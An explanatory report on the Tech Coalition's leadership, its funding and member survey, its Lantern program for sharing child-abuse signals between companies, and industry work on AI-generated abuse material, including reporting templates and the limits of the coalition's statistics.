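# The Tech Coalition's leadership and its child-safety work on generative AI

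## Who runs the Tech Coalition, 2006 to 2026

The Tech Coalition is an alliance of more than 60 technology companies that work together against the sexual exploitation and abuse of children online. Its members include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, TikTok and OpenAI, along with many smaller firms. Erin Saltman has led it as President and CEO since September 1, 2026, when she took over from Sean Litton. A board of executives from the member companies chooses the chief executive and guides the work, which the members fund.

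The coalition calls the harms it works against online child sexual exploitation and abuse (OCSEA). The term covers grooming (an adult winning a child's trust in order to abuse them), sextortion (threatening to release someone's sexual images unless they pay or send more) and livestreamed abuse. It also covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which includes images, video and other content that depict the sexual abuse of a child. US companies that become aware of apparent CSAM must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) through its CyberTipline reporting system.

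Companies recognise known CSAM by its hash, a digital fingerprint that software computes from a file. Once a reviewer has confirmed that an image shows abuse, its hash can go on a shared list, and other companies can check their users' files against the list without receiving the image itself. The Tech Coalition's *Annual Report 2024* describes two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also matches slightly altered ones. Neither works on images that nobody has reviewed, so for those companies use classifiers, machine-learning models that flag probable abuse, usually for a person to check.

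Much abuse runs across several services, where a list of known files is less useful. In an interview with Harris (2024), *Impunity has to be addressed*, Litton described a common pattern in which an offender meets a child on one platform, moves the conversation to a second, exchanges images on a third and takes payment through a fourth. Each company sees only one part, which may look harmless. A seller may also advertise CSAM with only a web address, so the platform carrying the advert has no image to scan, and the company hosting the address may never have looked at what is there. The coalition's main response to this problem is Lantern, its program for passing warning signs between companies.

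### From an after-hours network to a paid staff

According to the Tech Coalition, industry staff began meeting in 2005, although 2006 is the usual founding date. Trust and safety managers from rival companies met as volunteers, off the record, at the end of the working day. NCMEC sponsored the group at first. Litton told Harris that the group incorporated separately some five to ten years later and stayed fairly informal until about 2020. The tax filings on ProPublica's *Technology Coalition Inc* page support his account. They list one paid officer, the secretary Catherine Cummings, in every year from 2015 to 2020. In 2015 the coalition's only revenue was $487 in investment income.

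In 2020 the coalition's members relaunched it under a plan named Project Protect. The plan had five parts: new technology, independent research, joint action with governments and charities, knowledge sharing between companies, and transparency. It also raised the coalition's revenue from $257,436 in 2019 to $4.76 million in 2020, which allowed the coalition to hire.

Litton, who first appears in the filings for 2021, came from outside the technology industry. He told Fairbrother (2021), in *Safeguarding Podcast*, that he had started as a commercial litigator in Washington. After four or five years he moved to the International Justice Mission, a human rights organisation, and worked in Southeast Asia for about six years on cases of trafficking and child sexual abuse. His last position at the organisation was Global President. In announcing his successor, the coalition said he had spent five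 years as President and CEO, but he was first Executive Director and had the newer title by July 2024.

One early project, which no single company had much reason to take on alone, illustrates the staff's purpose. In 2021 companies could all read the same hashes, or digital fingerprints, for still images, but each used its own system for video, so one company's software couldn't read another's video hashes. Litton told Fairbrother that the coalition was building a "translator" with NCMEC and Thorn, a nonprofit that makes detection tools. By the end of 2025 the resulting system had hashed more than 784,000 videos, according to the Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* (2026), and Google and Meta were using it to search for the videos in NCMEC's database.

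Membership grew from 33 companies in early 2023 to 47 at the end of 2024 and 60 at the end of 2025. The thirteen companies that joined in 2025 included Reddit, NVIDIA and the image-model developer Stability AI. Automattic, a publishing company, joined in June 2026 and said it did so partly to support research that no company could drive by itself (Automattic, 2026).

### Litton's views and the handover

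Litton wanted companies to do more and argued for it on business grounds. He told Harris that a platform that becomes a haven for abusers will lose its users and advertisers. In the Tech Coalition's April 2026 press release *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025*, he described a failure of child safety as "an existential company risk".

But he also thought that the debate focused too much on companies and too little on offenders. Reports to NCMEC already ran into the millions, and police told him that the volume overwhelmed them. He worried about pressing companies to detect more when nobody could follow up on what they already sent. He argued that industry will always be on the defensive if offenders act with impunity, and that only "the power and the force of the state" can deter them, especially those who abuse children for money, because they weigh the chance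 of arrest.

Litton asked for regulation that is clear and consistent across countries. He said some draft codes would take a lawyer several days to read, and a small company without a lawyer may never read them. He also doubted how far regulators could reach, because they concentrate on the largest platforms while thousands of others remain, some of them outside any regulation. Litton knew how this might sound from someone who worked for industry, and told Harris that his job was to build the companies' capacity, not to defend them. His point about follow-up is fair, since a report that no one investigates protects few children, but it is also convenient for companies under pressure to find more abuse.

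Litton's emphasis had changed by June 11, 2026, when he published an op-ed in the Washington Examiner, *Child safety is a defining test for the tech industry* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee had called the heads of some of the largest platforms to testify. Litton wrote that NCMEC had received 21 million reports of suspected child exploitation in the previous year, and that "no single company can see the full picture". He named generative AI and financial sextortion as the threats that most needed a faster response, and urged platforms to give banks and payment firms intelligence they could act on. He did not endorse a bill or mention the overstretched police he had discussed in the 2024 interview.

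Litton announced in March 2026 that he would step down, and agreed to stay until a successor had been appointed and had settled in. The board searched globally with the help of a recruitment firm, and on July 21 the Tech Coalition (2026) named Saltman as his successor. Litton was to remain CEO until August 28, and Saltman was to start on September 1.

Saltman came from the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, where she was Senior Director of Membership and Programs. The forum's work on terrorist content is much like the Tech Coalition's work on child abuse. Earlier she had headed Meta's policy on counterterrorism and dangerous organisations for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and she had also worked at ISD Global, a research group that studies extremism. The coalition mentioned no previous post in child protection.

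Her published remarks on the job are general and date from July, before she started. She said companies "can make the greatest impact working together" and that she looked forward to learning from the staff and members. The Tech Coalition's *News* page lists four items between September 1 and late November 2026, on research, regulation and generative AI. None of the headlines is about her or a change of plan.

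### The board, the members and the money

On August 25, 2026, the Tech Coalition's *Our team* page listed eleven directors, one each from Google, Amazon, Snap, Discord, Microsoft, Verizon, Roblox, OpenAI, Apple, TikTok and Meta. The chair was Emily Cashman Kirstein, who leads Google's public policy on child safety. Five weeks earlier, the coalition's announcement of Saltman's appointment had identified Liz Thomas of Microsoft as chair. Thomas is not on the August list, and Mike Jackson has Microsoft's seat, so the chair most likely changed between the two dates.

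The Tech Coalition's *Board of Directors* page listed no one from OpenAI in mid-2025. By April 2026 it listed Chelsea Carlson, who leads OpenAI's child safety investigations.

Companies join at one of five levels: Foundational, Mission, Cornerstone, Bridge or Associate. An older list from the Tech Coalition, which has no Mission level, describes what members get at each level. Foundational members, which give the most money, automatically get a permanent seat on the board. Cornerstone and Bridge members are eligible for two-year board terms. Associates, which are small or new companies paying a lower rate, can take part in committees but can't join the board. These rules may have changed since.

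The Tech Coalition's *Membership criteria* page lists nine criteria for admission. An applicant must be a technology company with at least one product that child sexual exploitation could reasonably affect. It must prohibit child sexual exploitation material in its published rules and be able to receive and act on reports of illegal abuse. Most of the other criteria are softer commitments to support transparency, respect children's rights, engage with civil society and attend meetings. Firms whose main business is selling moderation tools or services cannot join.

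None of the nine requirements sets a performance standard, such as a share of abusive material that a company must catch, but they can still lead companies to change their practices. Wizz, a social app aimed at Gen Z, set up reporting to NCMEC and adopted better detection tools to qualify in 2025.

Membership starts at $10,000 a year, according to the Tech Coalition's *Join the global tech community protecting children online* page. The coalition says its members fund it and that it accepts no money from any government agency. In 2025 it also stated, in the footer of its *Knowledge Hub*, that it accepted none from NCMEC. For US tax purposes it is a business league, the category that includes chambers of commerce. The figures below come from the filings that ProPublica reproduces.

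| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0.26 million | $0.17 million | $0.55 million |
| 2020 | $4.76 million | $1.28 million | $4.03 million |
| 2021 | $6.22 million | $2.35 million | $7.91 million |
| 2022 | $3.84 million | $3.43 million | $8.32 million |
| 2023 | $2.32 million | $3.99 million | $6.65 million |
| 2024 | $4.29 million | $5.64 million | $5.30 million |

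The coalition built up a reserve from 2020 to 2022, its first three years under Project Protect. It then began to spend the reserve, and its net assets fell by $3 million between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. Contributions in 2024 were $3.95 million, an average of about $84,000 from each of its 47 members. That average is far above the entry price for membership, so the big companies presumably contribute most of the money. Litton's salary that year was $401,516, and the directors were unpaid.

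### What a milepost counts

Once a year the coalition surveys its members and counts their "mileposts", which are voluntary improvements in how a company protects children. Adopting a detection tool can be one, and so can publishing a transparency report or arranging support for the staff who review abusive material. For 2025 the coalition counted 317, against 122 for 2024. Of the 317, 98 concerned prevention, 117 detection and 102 the response to abuse once a company has found it. Fifty-seven of the 60 members answered, and 54 of them reported at least one milepost. (The Tech Coalition's *2025 Transparency report* (2026) web page credits the total to all 60.)

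Membership growth accounts for only a small part of the rise. Forty-five companies took part in the 2024 survey, averaging 2.7 mileposts each. At that rate, 57 companies would have produced about 155, but the average in 2025 was 5.6. The kind of company that joined may matter more than the number, because a newcomer with few protections has many easy steps left to take. The coalition does not separate new members' mileposts from those of long-standing members. It also does not publish any weighting, so a modest policy change could count as much as a rebuilt detection system.

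The survey also counts how many members use a given practice, and these figures are plainer and more informative if read as shares of the companies surveyed. The share of members with a reporting tool inside their products barely changed, from 80% in 2024 (36 of 45) to 81% in 2025 (46 of 57), though the Tech Coalition presents the increase from 36 to 46 as an expansion. The share sending supplemental reports, which give investigators more context than a basic report does, rose from 53% (24 of 45) to 68% (39 of 57), which does look like a change in practice.

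The survey measures companies' effort, not whether children suffered less abuse, so abuse could have grown even in a year with 317 improvements. The companies supply the answers and the coalition's staff add them up, according to the Tech Coalition's 2024 report. The coalition concedes on its *Driving industry impact* page that prevention is "difficult to quantify".

### Companies that measure themselves

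One objection is that the companies being measured also govern and fund the body that measures them. They fill in the survey, their executives sit on the board that reviews the results, and the largest funders have been entitled to seats. The companies also benefit from good results. Litton told Harris firmly that the coalition does not lobby, but the Tech Coalition lists the chance to "demonstrate leadership to your users, stakeholders and regulators" among the benefits of joining.

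Some of those companies are under heavy pressure over children's safety. In October, Compton (2026) reported in *Social media giants pressed to adopt tougher safeguards for children* that parents and advocates wanted TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat to match the safeguards Meta had adopted under an $18 billion settlement with 52 attorneys general. Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube's owner, Google, all had directors on the coalition's board in August. The settlement shows how much these companies stand to gain from looking responsible, though it is not evidence that anyone slanted a survey answer.

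Litton defended the coalition's privacy as necessary for candour. He told Fairbrother that companies must have "a safe place" where they can admit what is going badly without fear of punishment, and where a newcomer can learn in weeks what took others fifteen years. A new AI company is unlikely to employ a child safety expert, but in the coalition it can question some of the best. Only industry takes part in the working groups, under a non-disclosure agreement. Litton told Harris that, in his experience, people keep talking when outsiders are in the room but become more guarded.

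The argument for confidentiality is persuasive for the working groups. An engineer is unlikely to describe a gap in her company's detection in front of a regulator, and offenders could exploit published minutes. The argument is much weaker for the survey, because an outside auditor could check the answers under the same non-disclosure agreement, and the coalition could publish each company's mileposts without opening any meetings. Its 2025 report describes no outside check and gives only combined totals. The coalition links to individual members' transparency reports, but those are also self-reported.

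The coalition does publish unflattering figures about its members. In 2025, 13 members had no video hashing, though some of them may not host video. Only 12 used a classifier to detect grooming, and the most common way of establishing a user's age was still to ask the user. But the coalition has no visible means of making a member do better. When Fairbrother pressed Litton on internet companies that disclaim responsibility for what crosses their networks, he answered that each company makes its own judgment about where to intervene.

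## Lantern, the program for sharing warning signs between companies

Lantern requires more of a company than coalition membership does. Each participant signs a legal agreement with the others and has a yearly compliance review, and it can lose its place if it fails. Participants get access to a shared database of signals, such as web addresses, hashes and usernames, that may point to abuse on their own services. Each company still decides for itself how to respond to a signal.

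The coalition and several of its members spent about two years developing and piloting the program. Meta supplied the technical system, and says it carried out an investigation during the pilot after the file-storage company MEGA shared web addresses through Lantern (Meta, 2023). Lantern officially launched in August 2023, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, and was announced publicly that November. In August 2024 the coalition began a second pilot with payment companies, and on May 14, 2026, it opened Lantern to financial institutions worldwide. The program had 35 participants in June 2026, according to the Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* page.

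### Who can take part

Lantern is free, and companies can apply without belonging to the coalition. Applicants must show that they have staff who can review signals and investigate by hand, a privacy policy that tells users how their information is shared, and a way for users to appeal. Governments, police forces, charities and researchers cannot join.

Every year, staff at participating companies take training, and each company completes a survey and an assessment of how it handles the data. One of the 26 companies enrolled in 2024 could not meet the requirements, and the Tech Coalition did not let it continue.

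According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, 31 companies had enrolled in Lantern by the end of that year, but only 15 shared any signals that year, up from 8 in 2024. Adobe, Cloudflare and Zoom were among eight companies that did not yet contribute regularly.

### How a signal travels

Suppose a social network finds an account that sells CSAM. It deals with the account under its own rules and, if the activity is illegal, reports it to the authorities. Its investigators then look for details that might help other companies, such as the seller's username, an email address or a link in the advert. They may share these details only if sharing is necessary, proportionate and allowed by both the law and the company's privacy policy. The program's rules also require a manual review before anything goes into the database.

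The investigators attach at least one tag from a common vocabulary, such as "sextortion" or "CSAM distributor", and record how serious the violation is and whether the company has reviewed it. They can also name another platform the offender seems to use. In 2025 companies flagged 24 platforms this way, up from 10 the year before. The signal then goes to ThreatExchange, Meta's system for exchanging information about threats, where the uploader can make it visible to all or only selected participants.

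Another company can now check the signal against its own service. In 2025, five companies did this through an automated connection, 22 used a user interface, and four had not finished setting up their access. If there is a match, the second company has to investigate the account or file itself, and may act only if it finds a breach of its own rules. Lantern does not ban anyone automatically. The company can then report what it found, which helps the others judge the quality of the signal.

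The manual review gives less assurance for web addresses, the largest category of signal. Most of those uploaded in 2024 had only the general CSAM tag. The Tech Coalition suggested that companies had come across the links in adverts or discussions and uploaded them without opening them. Staff may have good reasons not to open such links, but they can then only suspect what the links lead to.

### From Meta to Cash App and Xbox

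In a 2025 case that shows what Lantern can add, police asked Meta for information about a man who was sharing original abuse material of a child. Meta investigated and found attempts to arrange meetings with minors in exchange for money, goods or services. The man seemed to belong to a network, and some of its members had access to children. These members included a mother and a babysitter who said they had sexually abused minors.

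Meta sent a report to NCMEC and shared what it had learned as signals in Lantern. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used the signals to identify 18 connected accounts that it suspected of buying or selling CSAM. It closed the accounts, banned the users and reported them. Microsoft found several Xbox accounts linked to the case and took action against them.

The Tech Coalition says Block would have struggled to recognise the payments as related to abuse without Meta's information, which is credible because a payment record rarely reveals what the buyer received. Lantern's contribution to the arrests is less clear. Police were already investigating before Meta looked, and they later confirmed that Meta's information had contributed to a multi-agency investigation that ended in several arrests. The coalition does not say whether anything Block or Microsoft found played a part.

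Meta also appears in the other three case studies that the coalition published for 2025. In two of them, Meta raised the alarm. In the third, signals from the streaming service Twitch led Meta to a man who appeared to be a head coach at a children's football academy in the UK. Police later arrested him. Meta therefore has a large role for a single participant, since it hosts the database and appears in every one of these case studies.

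### The human rights assessment

Before the launch, the coalition commissioned Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a nonprofit that advises companies, to study whom Lantern might harm. BSR worked from April to August 2023 and consulted participating companies, child-rights groups and digital-rights groups. Its *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023) supports the program's purpose and describes online child abuse as one of the gravest harms connected with technology companies, but it is also fairly blunt about the program's risks.

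The main risk is that one company's mistake can spread to others. A company that wrongly suspects a user may close that user's account. If it also uploads its suspicion to Lantern, other companies may act on it without having seen the conversation behind it. The user could then lose access to several services and have to appeal to each separately. Lantern's rules require every company to check for itself, but BSR warned that some participants might act on signals automatically because they had few moderators or a different philosophy of moderation.

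BSR expected errors to be more likely for behaviour such as grooming, which has no standard definition, than for CSAM. It also expected them to affect some groups more than others. Political campaigns have accused gay and transgender people of grooming, so prejudice could influence the signals. Sex workers post more sexual content, and image classifiers can misjudge the ages of people of colour. In the worst cases, BSR thought, a wrong signal could contribute to an arrest. The database also holds identifying details about suspected offenders, which governments might seek for other purposes.

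BSR made 19 recommendations. It wanted mandatory training and regular check-ins with participants, stricter review of signals that identify a person, time limits on personal data, and a technical barrier to downloading the whole database. It advised the coalition to set up an advisory board with digital-rights experts, and to publish how many signals proved unsubstantiated and how many accounts companies had removed in error. It also recommended looking into outside audits and access for trusted researchers once the program had matured. (The explanation beneath that recommendation is about reporting tools on Twitch and seems to have strayed in from another assessment, so BSR gave no detail on how an audit would work.)

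The Tech Coalition replied that it had already implemented nine of the recommendations and was pursuing or investigating the other ten. It did not list the nine. It promised only to explore whether audits and researcher access were possible under privacy law and would improve the program.

Some of the later changes to Lantern match BSR's advice. By the end of 2024 the coalition had introduced annual training with BSR's help, two-factor authentication and the option of sharing with selected companies. It had also adopted a policy of refusing government requests wherever it legally could. Three participants told the coalition that year that they had received requests for information related to Lantern, though it did not publish who made the requests or what the companies handed over. In 2025 the coalition had BSR review two newer areas, payment companies and AI-generated material. But neither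 annual report since the assessment describes an outside audit, an advisory board or access for researchers, and neither gives the number of accounts that companies removed in error.

The coalition has also loosened one of its original safeguards. In 2023 it barred all information about children and teenage users from the database, apart from hashes of CSAM. BSR advised keeping the ban unless evidence showed that sharing such data was necessary. In 2025 the coalition introduced a protocol for sharing signals about minors who abuse other children. A company must verify the information with extra care, attach a special tag and share it only with the company directly concerned.

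Two of the 2025 case studies involve such suspects: a 13-year-old girl who may have abused her infant sibling, and a 17-year-old boy who appeared to have coerced at least two girls into producing abuse material. It would be hard to argue that Meta should have kept either case to itself. Still, two grave cases do not settle the general question. The coalition said it created the protocol because companies were detecting more young offenders, but that is not the evidence of necessity BSR had in mind.

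### More signals, fewer enforcement actions

Participants report the accounts, web addresses and pieces of content that they acted on because of Lantern. The figures exclude any action the original uploader had already taken. The figures up to the end of 2023, which include the pilot, come from the Tech Coalition's *Expanding Lantern to the Financial Sector*, and the rest come from its two later annual reports on Lantern. The first signal count is the cumulative total at the end of 2024 minus that year's uploads.

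| Period | Companies enrolled at end | Signals shared | Accounts acted on | Web addresses acted on | Pieces of content acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To end of 2023 | 12 | 768,044 | 30,989 | 389 | 1,293 |
| 2024 | 26 | 296,336 | 102,082 | 135,077 | 7,048 |
| 2025 | 31 | 983,602 | 31,504 | 27,646 | 17,778 |

(The web page for the coalition's general annual report swaps the 2025 totals for web addresses and content.)

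Companies shared more than three times as many signals in 2025 as in 2024, but the number of enforcement actions they reported fell from 244,207 to 76,928. The Tech Coalition does not compare the two years' results. It calls the 2025 figures a minimum because companies report outcomes voluntarily and some are still working out how to track them.

That is a reasonable description of any one year, but it does not explain a fall, because the number of companies sharing outcomes rose from 9 to 21 in 2025. (Elsewhere the coalition gives these numbers as 10 and 26, and it also gives a second total for accounts in 2025, 31,485.) Under-reporting could account for the drop only if a company with large numbers in 2024 had stopped reporting or changed how it counted. The coalition publishes only combined totals, so outsiders can't tell whether that happened.

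A change in what companies shared better explains the fall in accounts acted on. Account information, such as usernames and email addresses, fell from 52,761 signals in 2024 to 6,941 in 2025, when web addresses and hashes made up 96% of the total. A username can lead an investigator straight to a suspect, while a hash finds only copies of one file, on services that scan for it. With 87% fewer account signals, a 69% drop in accounts acted on is not surprising. Action against content, which hashes help identify, went up. The Tech Coalition had said in its 2024 report that it was giving priority to small, high-quality uploads over large-scale data, but sharing moved in the opposite direction in 2025.

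Companies shared four times as many web addresses as in 2024 but acted on about a fifth as many, which the change of mix does not explain. The cause may be a change in how the addresses were counted. The 2024 figure of 135,077 consisted of 123,044 links that companies had blocked users from sending and only 12,033 pages that a hosting company had removed. For 2025 the coalition gives a single total of 27,646 addresses "detected and enforced against" and does not mention blocking. If that total leaves out blocked links, it should be compared with the 12,033, and the number more than doubled. The definition of content also changed, from pieces of CSAM to anything that broke a company's rules on child sexual exploitation, so the broader definition may account for some of the increase in content.

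Some signals also arrived too late to be useful. The Tech Coalition wants companies to share more recent events, so that fewer signals concern "stale activity" that others have already found and dealt with. In the case of the 17-year-old, for example, Meta's signals pointed to some accounts that Roblox and Discord had already removed. Such matches don't add to the totals, but the coalition plans to start recording them in 2026. Although they don't stop anyone new, a company can use them to confirm that its own detection works.

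Another possibility is that 2024 was unusually high. Enrolment rose by 14 that year and by only five in 2025. A new member can check its platform against years of old signals, but it can clear that backlog only once. The Tech Coalition describes a company that checked old signals and found several users discussing the sexual abuse of their own children.

So the fall does not prove that Lantern worked less well in 2025. But nearly a million signals is not much of an achievement in itself, because most were links and hashes that companies are still learning to use. Only a tiny share of the signals concerned an offender's approach to a child, the pattern Litton described when he explained why companies needed to cooperate. In 2025, companies tagged 2,375 signals for grooming and 1,215 for sextortion.

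The share of signals that lead to a confirmed violation would be more informative, but the coalition has published such a rate only once. In a 2024 trial, one company noticed that people posting CSAM were telling others to contact certain usernames on a second platform. It sent the usernames to that platform, which took action against 73.5% of them. The coalition did not say how many usernames there were, and a tip sent directly to the right company should lead to action more often than an entry in a general database. Still, the result suggests that a few well-targeted signals can be more useful than a very large number of hashes.

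The coalition publishes no comparable figures on mistakes, such as how many users appealed or how many actions companies reversed. Companies withdrew 21,504 signals from the database in 2024 and 44,210 in 2025 because the signals had reached their time limit or no longer met the program's rules. Knowing how many were withdrawn for each reason would have given at least a rough idea of the error rate. However, the coalition keeps only the date and type of a withdrawn signal, so it probably could not work out those numbers now.

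### Payment companies

In 2023, BSR suggested that the coalition consider other industries, including financial services, while taking care with the new risks. The pilot began in August 2024 with Block and Western Union. PayPal joined later, after participants noticed more PayPal account names in sextortion schemes against minors. Litton aimed to "disrupt the financial incentives" behind the abuse (quoted in Block, 2024).

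The coalition gave the payment companies a database separate from the main program, where they could receive signals but not contribute any. Technology companies chose whether to take part, and could share a signal only when they had confirmed a financial element, such as a transaction. They began sharing in the last quarter of 2024, and the pilot ran through the first half of 2025.

In that time MEGA, Meta and Snap shared 1,935 signals, which helped trigger 108 investigations by the payment companies, according to the Tech Coalition's *Integrating financial institutions into Lantern*. That is about one investigation for every 18 signals, though several signals may have concerned the same suspect. Some of the investigations had led to reports to the US government by the time the coalition published the results in July 2025.

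The coalition called the results strong and made financial institutions a permanent part of Lantern. Its public summary only weakly supports that judgment because it leaves out how many investigations confirmed abuse, how many accounts the companies closed and how many customers turned out to have done nothing wrong. A fuller report exists, but only coalition members and Lantern participants can ask for it.

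Early in the pilot, the Tech Coalition found that investigators made the most progress when they had a confirmed transaction with a known date and amount, and that they often received too little context. Tori Hill, who directs a team of investigative analysts at Western Union, said the sextortion leads were particularly useful because the company gets very few such leads from the police.

Mistakes could do more harm in the financial program than on social media, where someone who wrongly loses an account may be cut off from friends. Someone who wrongly loses a payment account may be unable to receive wages or pay rent. BSR later reviewed the financial program, starting from the principle that access to financial services enables other rights.

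The coalition first admitted only US financial institutions to Lantern. Since May 2026 it has considered applicants from any country, checking that each one can lawfully receive the signals. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern expands to financial institutions worldwide*, the coalition is prioritizing firms that handle payments between individuals and is still assessing how well the program suits banks and crypto platforms. All of these institutions can only receive signals, not share them. The restriction limits how far customers' financial data can spread, but it also prevents a payment company that discovers a new buyer of abuse material from sending that lead to the platforms through Lantern.

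## Joint work on AI-generated abuse material since 2023

Generative AI weakened hash matching, the companies' oldest defence against CSAM, because image generators can continually produce new material. Newly created material matches no existing hash, as ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free moderation software, explained in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

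The companies have responded by using classifiers. According to the Tech Coalition's annual report, the number of members using one for images rose from 13 in 2022 to 41 in 2025, and the number using one for video rose from 4 to 32. Both numbers grew much faster than the coalition's membership.

The coalition's definition of AI-generated CSAM covers images that a model makes from scratch and photographs of real children altered with AI. "Nudify" apps, for example, turn an ordinary picture of a clothed child into a nude one. In *Addressing AI-generated child sexual exploitation and abuse*, the coalition also describes text generators that role-play abuse or write instructions for it, and people who build and sell custom CSAM generators.

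Police first need to establish whether there is a child to rescue. A realistic image might show no real person, a girl whose school photograph a classmate altered, or a child who is being abused now. Police can't tell which from a report that contains little more than the file and a username. An investigator who guesses wrong may spend days looking for a child who does not exist, or leave a real one in danger.

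### What the report counts include

NCMEC received 4,700 CyberTipline reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to the newsletter The Initial Report (2026). ThreatCluster's *NCMEC Reports Surge in Child Exploitation Linked to AI* puts the total number of reports NCMEC received in 2025 at 21.3 million, so about 7% involved generative AI.

Offenders' use of AI almost certainly grew in 2025, but a 22-fold rise in reports is weak evidence that it grew that much. As ROOST notes, hotline figures measure what companies detect and report, so better tools can raise them even if abuse does not increase.

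Training data complicates the count further. Developers train image models on huge collections of pictures, some of which may show real abuse from years ago. A US developer that scans its collection and finds apparent CSAM has to report it, even though nobody used AI to make the image and no user did anything wrong. One large scan could add many reports at once. The yearly total is therefore a poor guide to how much abuse material people are making with AI, unless it comes with the number of reports that came from training data.

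### The 2023 briefing and its four undertakings

Coalition members began meeting regularly about generative AI in 2023. That December, representatives of 26 member companies met child-safety experts, advocates and police at a briefing in Washington. The Tech Coalition announced four undertakings afterwards:

- to help companies explore red teaming (testing a system by deliberately trying to make it cause harm), with input from the US Department of Justice;
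- to use Lantern to exchange information that would help developers evaluate their models and reduce the risks;
- to review and update the Industry Classification System, the coalition's common scheme for sorting abuse images, to cover AI-generated material;
- to develop a process with NCMEC for reporting such material.

The red-teaming work led to guidance for members. Two more briefings followed, in London on May 9, 2024, and in Brussels on November 21, according to the Tech Coalition's *Newsroom*. The London guests included the Home Office and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline for reporting abuse images. Europol, Interpol and the European Commission came to the Brussels meeting. The coalition used both meetings to announce research grants and to collect comments on its reporting work.

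### The classification system

Many companies use the Industry Classification System when they send images and videos to NCMEC. Its long-standing categories are A1, A2, B1 and B2. The letter shows whether the child appears to be prepubescent (A) or to have reached puberty (B). The number shows whether the material depicts a sex act (1) or a sexualised display of the child's body (2).

These categories describe what a picture shows, so a photograph and a wholly synthetic image could both be A1. An investigator can tell from the category how severe the content is but not whether the child is real, which is presumably why the coalition promised an update.

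The promise soon became weaker. In December 2023 the coalition said it would "review and update" the system. By the Brussels briefing eleven months later, it was reviewing the system "to consider whether any updates are required". In its Lantern report for 2025, the coalition said that Lantern's own CSAM tags would follow the same system from 2026. That should make signals easier to compare with NCMEC reports, but the coalition did not mention a category for AI content.

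### Templates for reporting to NCMEC

A working group that included leading AI companies drew up a template for reporting AI-generated CSAM that a company finds in use, and the Tech Coalition had a version ready by May 2024. NCMEC advised on the template, and the coalition then sought comments from Britain's National Crime Agency, Interpol and Europol.

The template calls for the user's prompts, the model's output and any sharing of the material on other platforms. Investigators can learn a good deal from a prompt that they can't learn from the finished picture. If the user uploaded a photograph and asked the model to undress the person in it, there is probably a real child to identify, and the original photograph may help. If the user typed only a description, the search for a victim is less urgent, though the user may still be dangerous. Police can use the information about sharing to identify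 other companies that might hold evidence.

A second template covers CSAM that companies accidentally generate while red teaming image models, when testers try to get round a model's safeguards. Companies send this material to NCMEC, and without an explanation the report would look much like one about an offender. The template makes clear that the image came from a controlled test and that there is no typical suspect or victim, so NCMEC and the police can sort the report quickly and spend their time elsewhere.

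Neither template suits a developer that finds abuse images in its training data. There is no user to investigate, but the image may well show a real child, possibly one the police have never identified. An investigator would want to know where the developer got the file and whether it is still online. The Tech Coalition's 2025 report, in its account of AI reporting, covers only the two situations the templates address. If scans of training data produce reports in bulk, a standard template for them could save NCMEC more work than the red-teaming template does.

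NCMEC has been changing the CyberTipline's data format so that companies can report details of AI-generated abuse in a structured way. The coalition says its template helped shape the changes. The extra details are optional, so the new format's usefulness will depend on how much companies use it.

Companies' wider reporting record gives some reason for doubt. The Senate Judiciary Committee has been investigating eight large technology companies, including the coalition members Meta and Roblox, over inadequate reports. According to ThreatCluster, the eight sent about 17 million reports, many without details that investigators need. The inquiry covers CSAM reports in general, most of which a template for AI cases could not have fixed. According to the Tech Coalition's *Building child safety capacity, together* (2026), companies at the coalition's July 2026 members' meeting were still discussing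 what would make reports more useful to recipients.

Some companies also label individual files. Google marked at least one file as AI-generated in roughly 5,800 of 53,000 reports to NCMEC (about 11%). John Shehan, a senior vice president at NCMEC, said such labels help analysts prioritize cases where a real child may be in immediate danger. The labels could also mislead analysts, because an altered photograph of a real child is AI-generated too, and a detector may mistake a genuine photograph for a synthetic one. It is safest to treat a label as one clue among several, which is a good reason to send the prompt with it.

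### AI-related signals in Lantern

Companies shared 327 AI-related signals through Lantern in 2024 and 5,641 in 2025, according to the Tech Coalition's Lantern report. The 2025 figure was still only about 0.6% of that year's signals. All 5,641 were web addresses shared by social media companies, most commonly links to nudify services. Some led to apps in major app stores and others to services on the open web.

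A social network can block these links or refuse the adverts, and an app store can remove the app. The links are much less useful to a company that builds image models, which would learn more from the prompts offenders use to get past its safeguards. In 2023 the coalition talked of sharing information to support safety evaluations. Companies can share prompts through Lantern, and the coalition counted a combined 32,729 prompts and keywords for 2025, but none of the signals it counted as AI-related was a prompt.

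AI companies contributed none of the AI-related signals. They may see an offender's requests before any image reaches a social network, so the signals lacked some of the earliest evidence. The coalition said it would recruit more AI companies in 2026 and start regular meetings of investigators, where participants that offer AI services could agree on what to share and how to use what they receive. OpenAI had joined Lantern by mid-November 2026.

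Before encouraging more of this sharing, the coalition asked BSR, the nonprofit that had assessed Lantern's human rights risks in 2023, to review AI-related signals. BSR expected AI to increase the volume of abuse that companies see and to require more detailed information for the police. It also thought more of the offenders would be minors.

The last two predictions are in tension. A teenager who uses a nudify app on a classmate's picture can seriously harm her, and the school or the police may need to know. But once several companies hold detailed information about the case, it could affect a 14-year-old offender for a long time. Lantern's special rules for signals about young offenders apply here, and BSR's finding suggests that companies will need them more often.

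BSR's recommendations, as the coalition summarises them, are less specific than its findings. They cover AI-related signals and payment companies. BSR mostly asks the coalition to enforce its existing rules by checking signals for quality, keeping the tags and guidance up to date, vetting applicants carefully and insisting on yearly compliance. The published points include no method for confirming that an image is AI-generated before a company shares a signal about it.

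### Research on AI and abuse

The coalition also pays for outside research through a fund it launched in 2020 with Safe Online, an organisation that finances work against online child abuse. By the end of 2025 the fund had put more than $2.75 million into 16 projects. It devoted its fourth round to generative AI and funded three projects.

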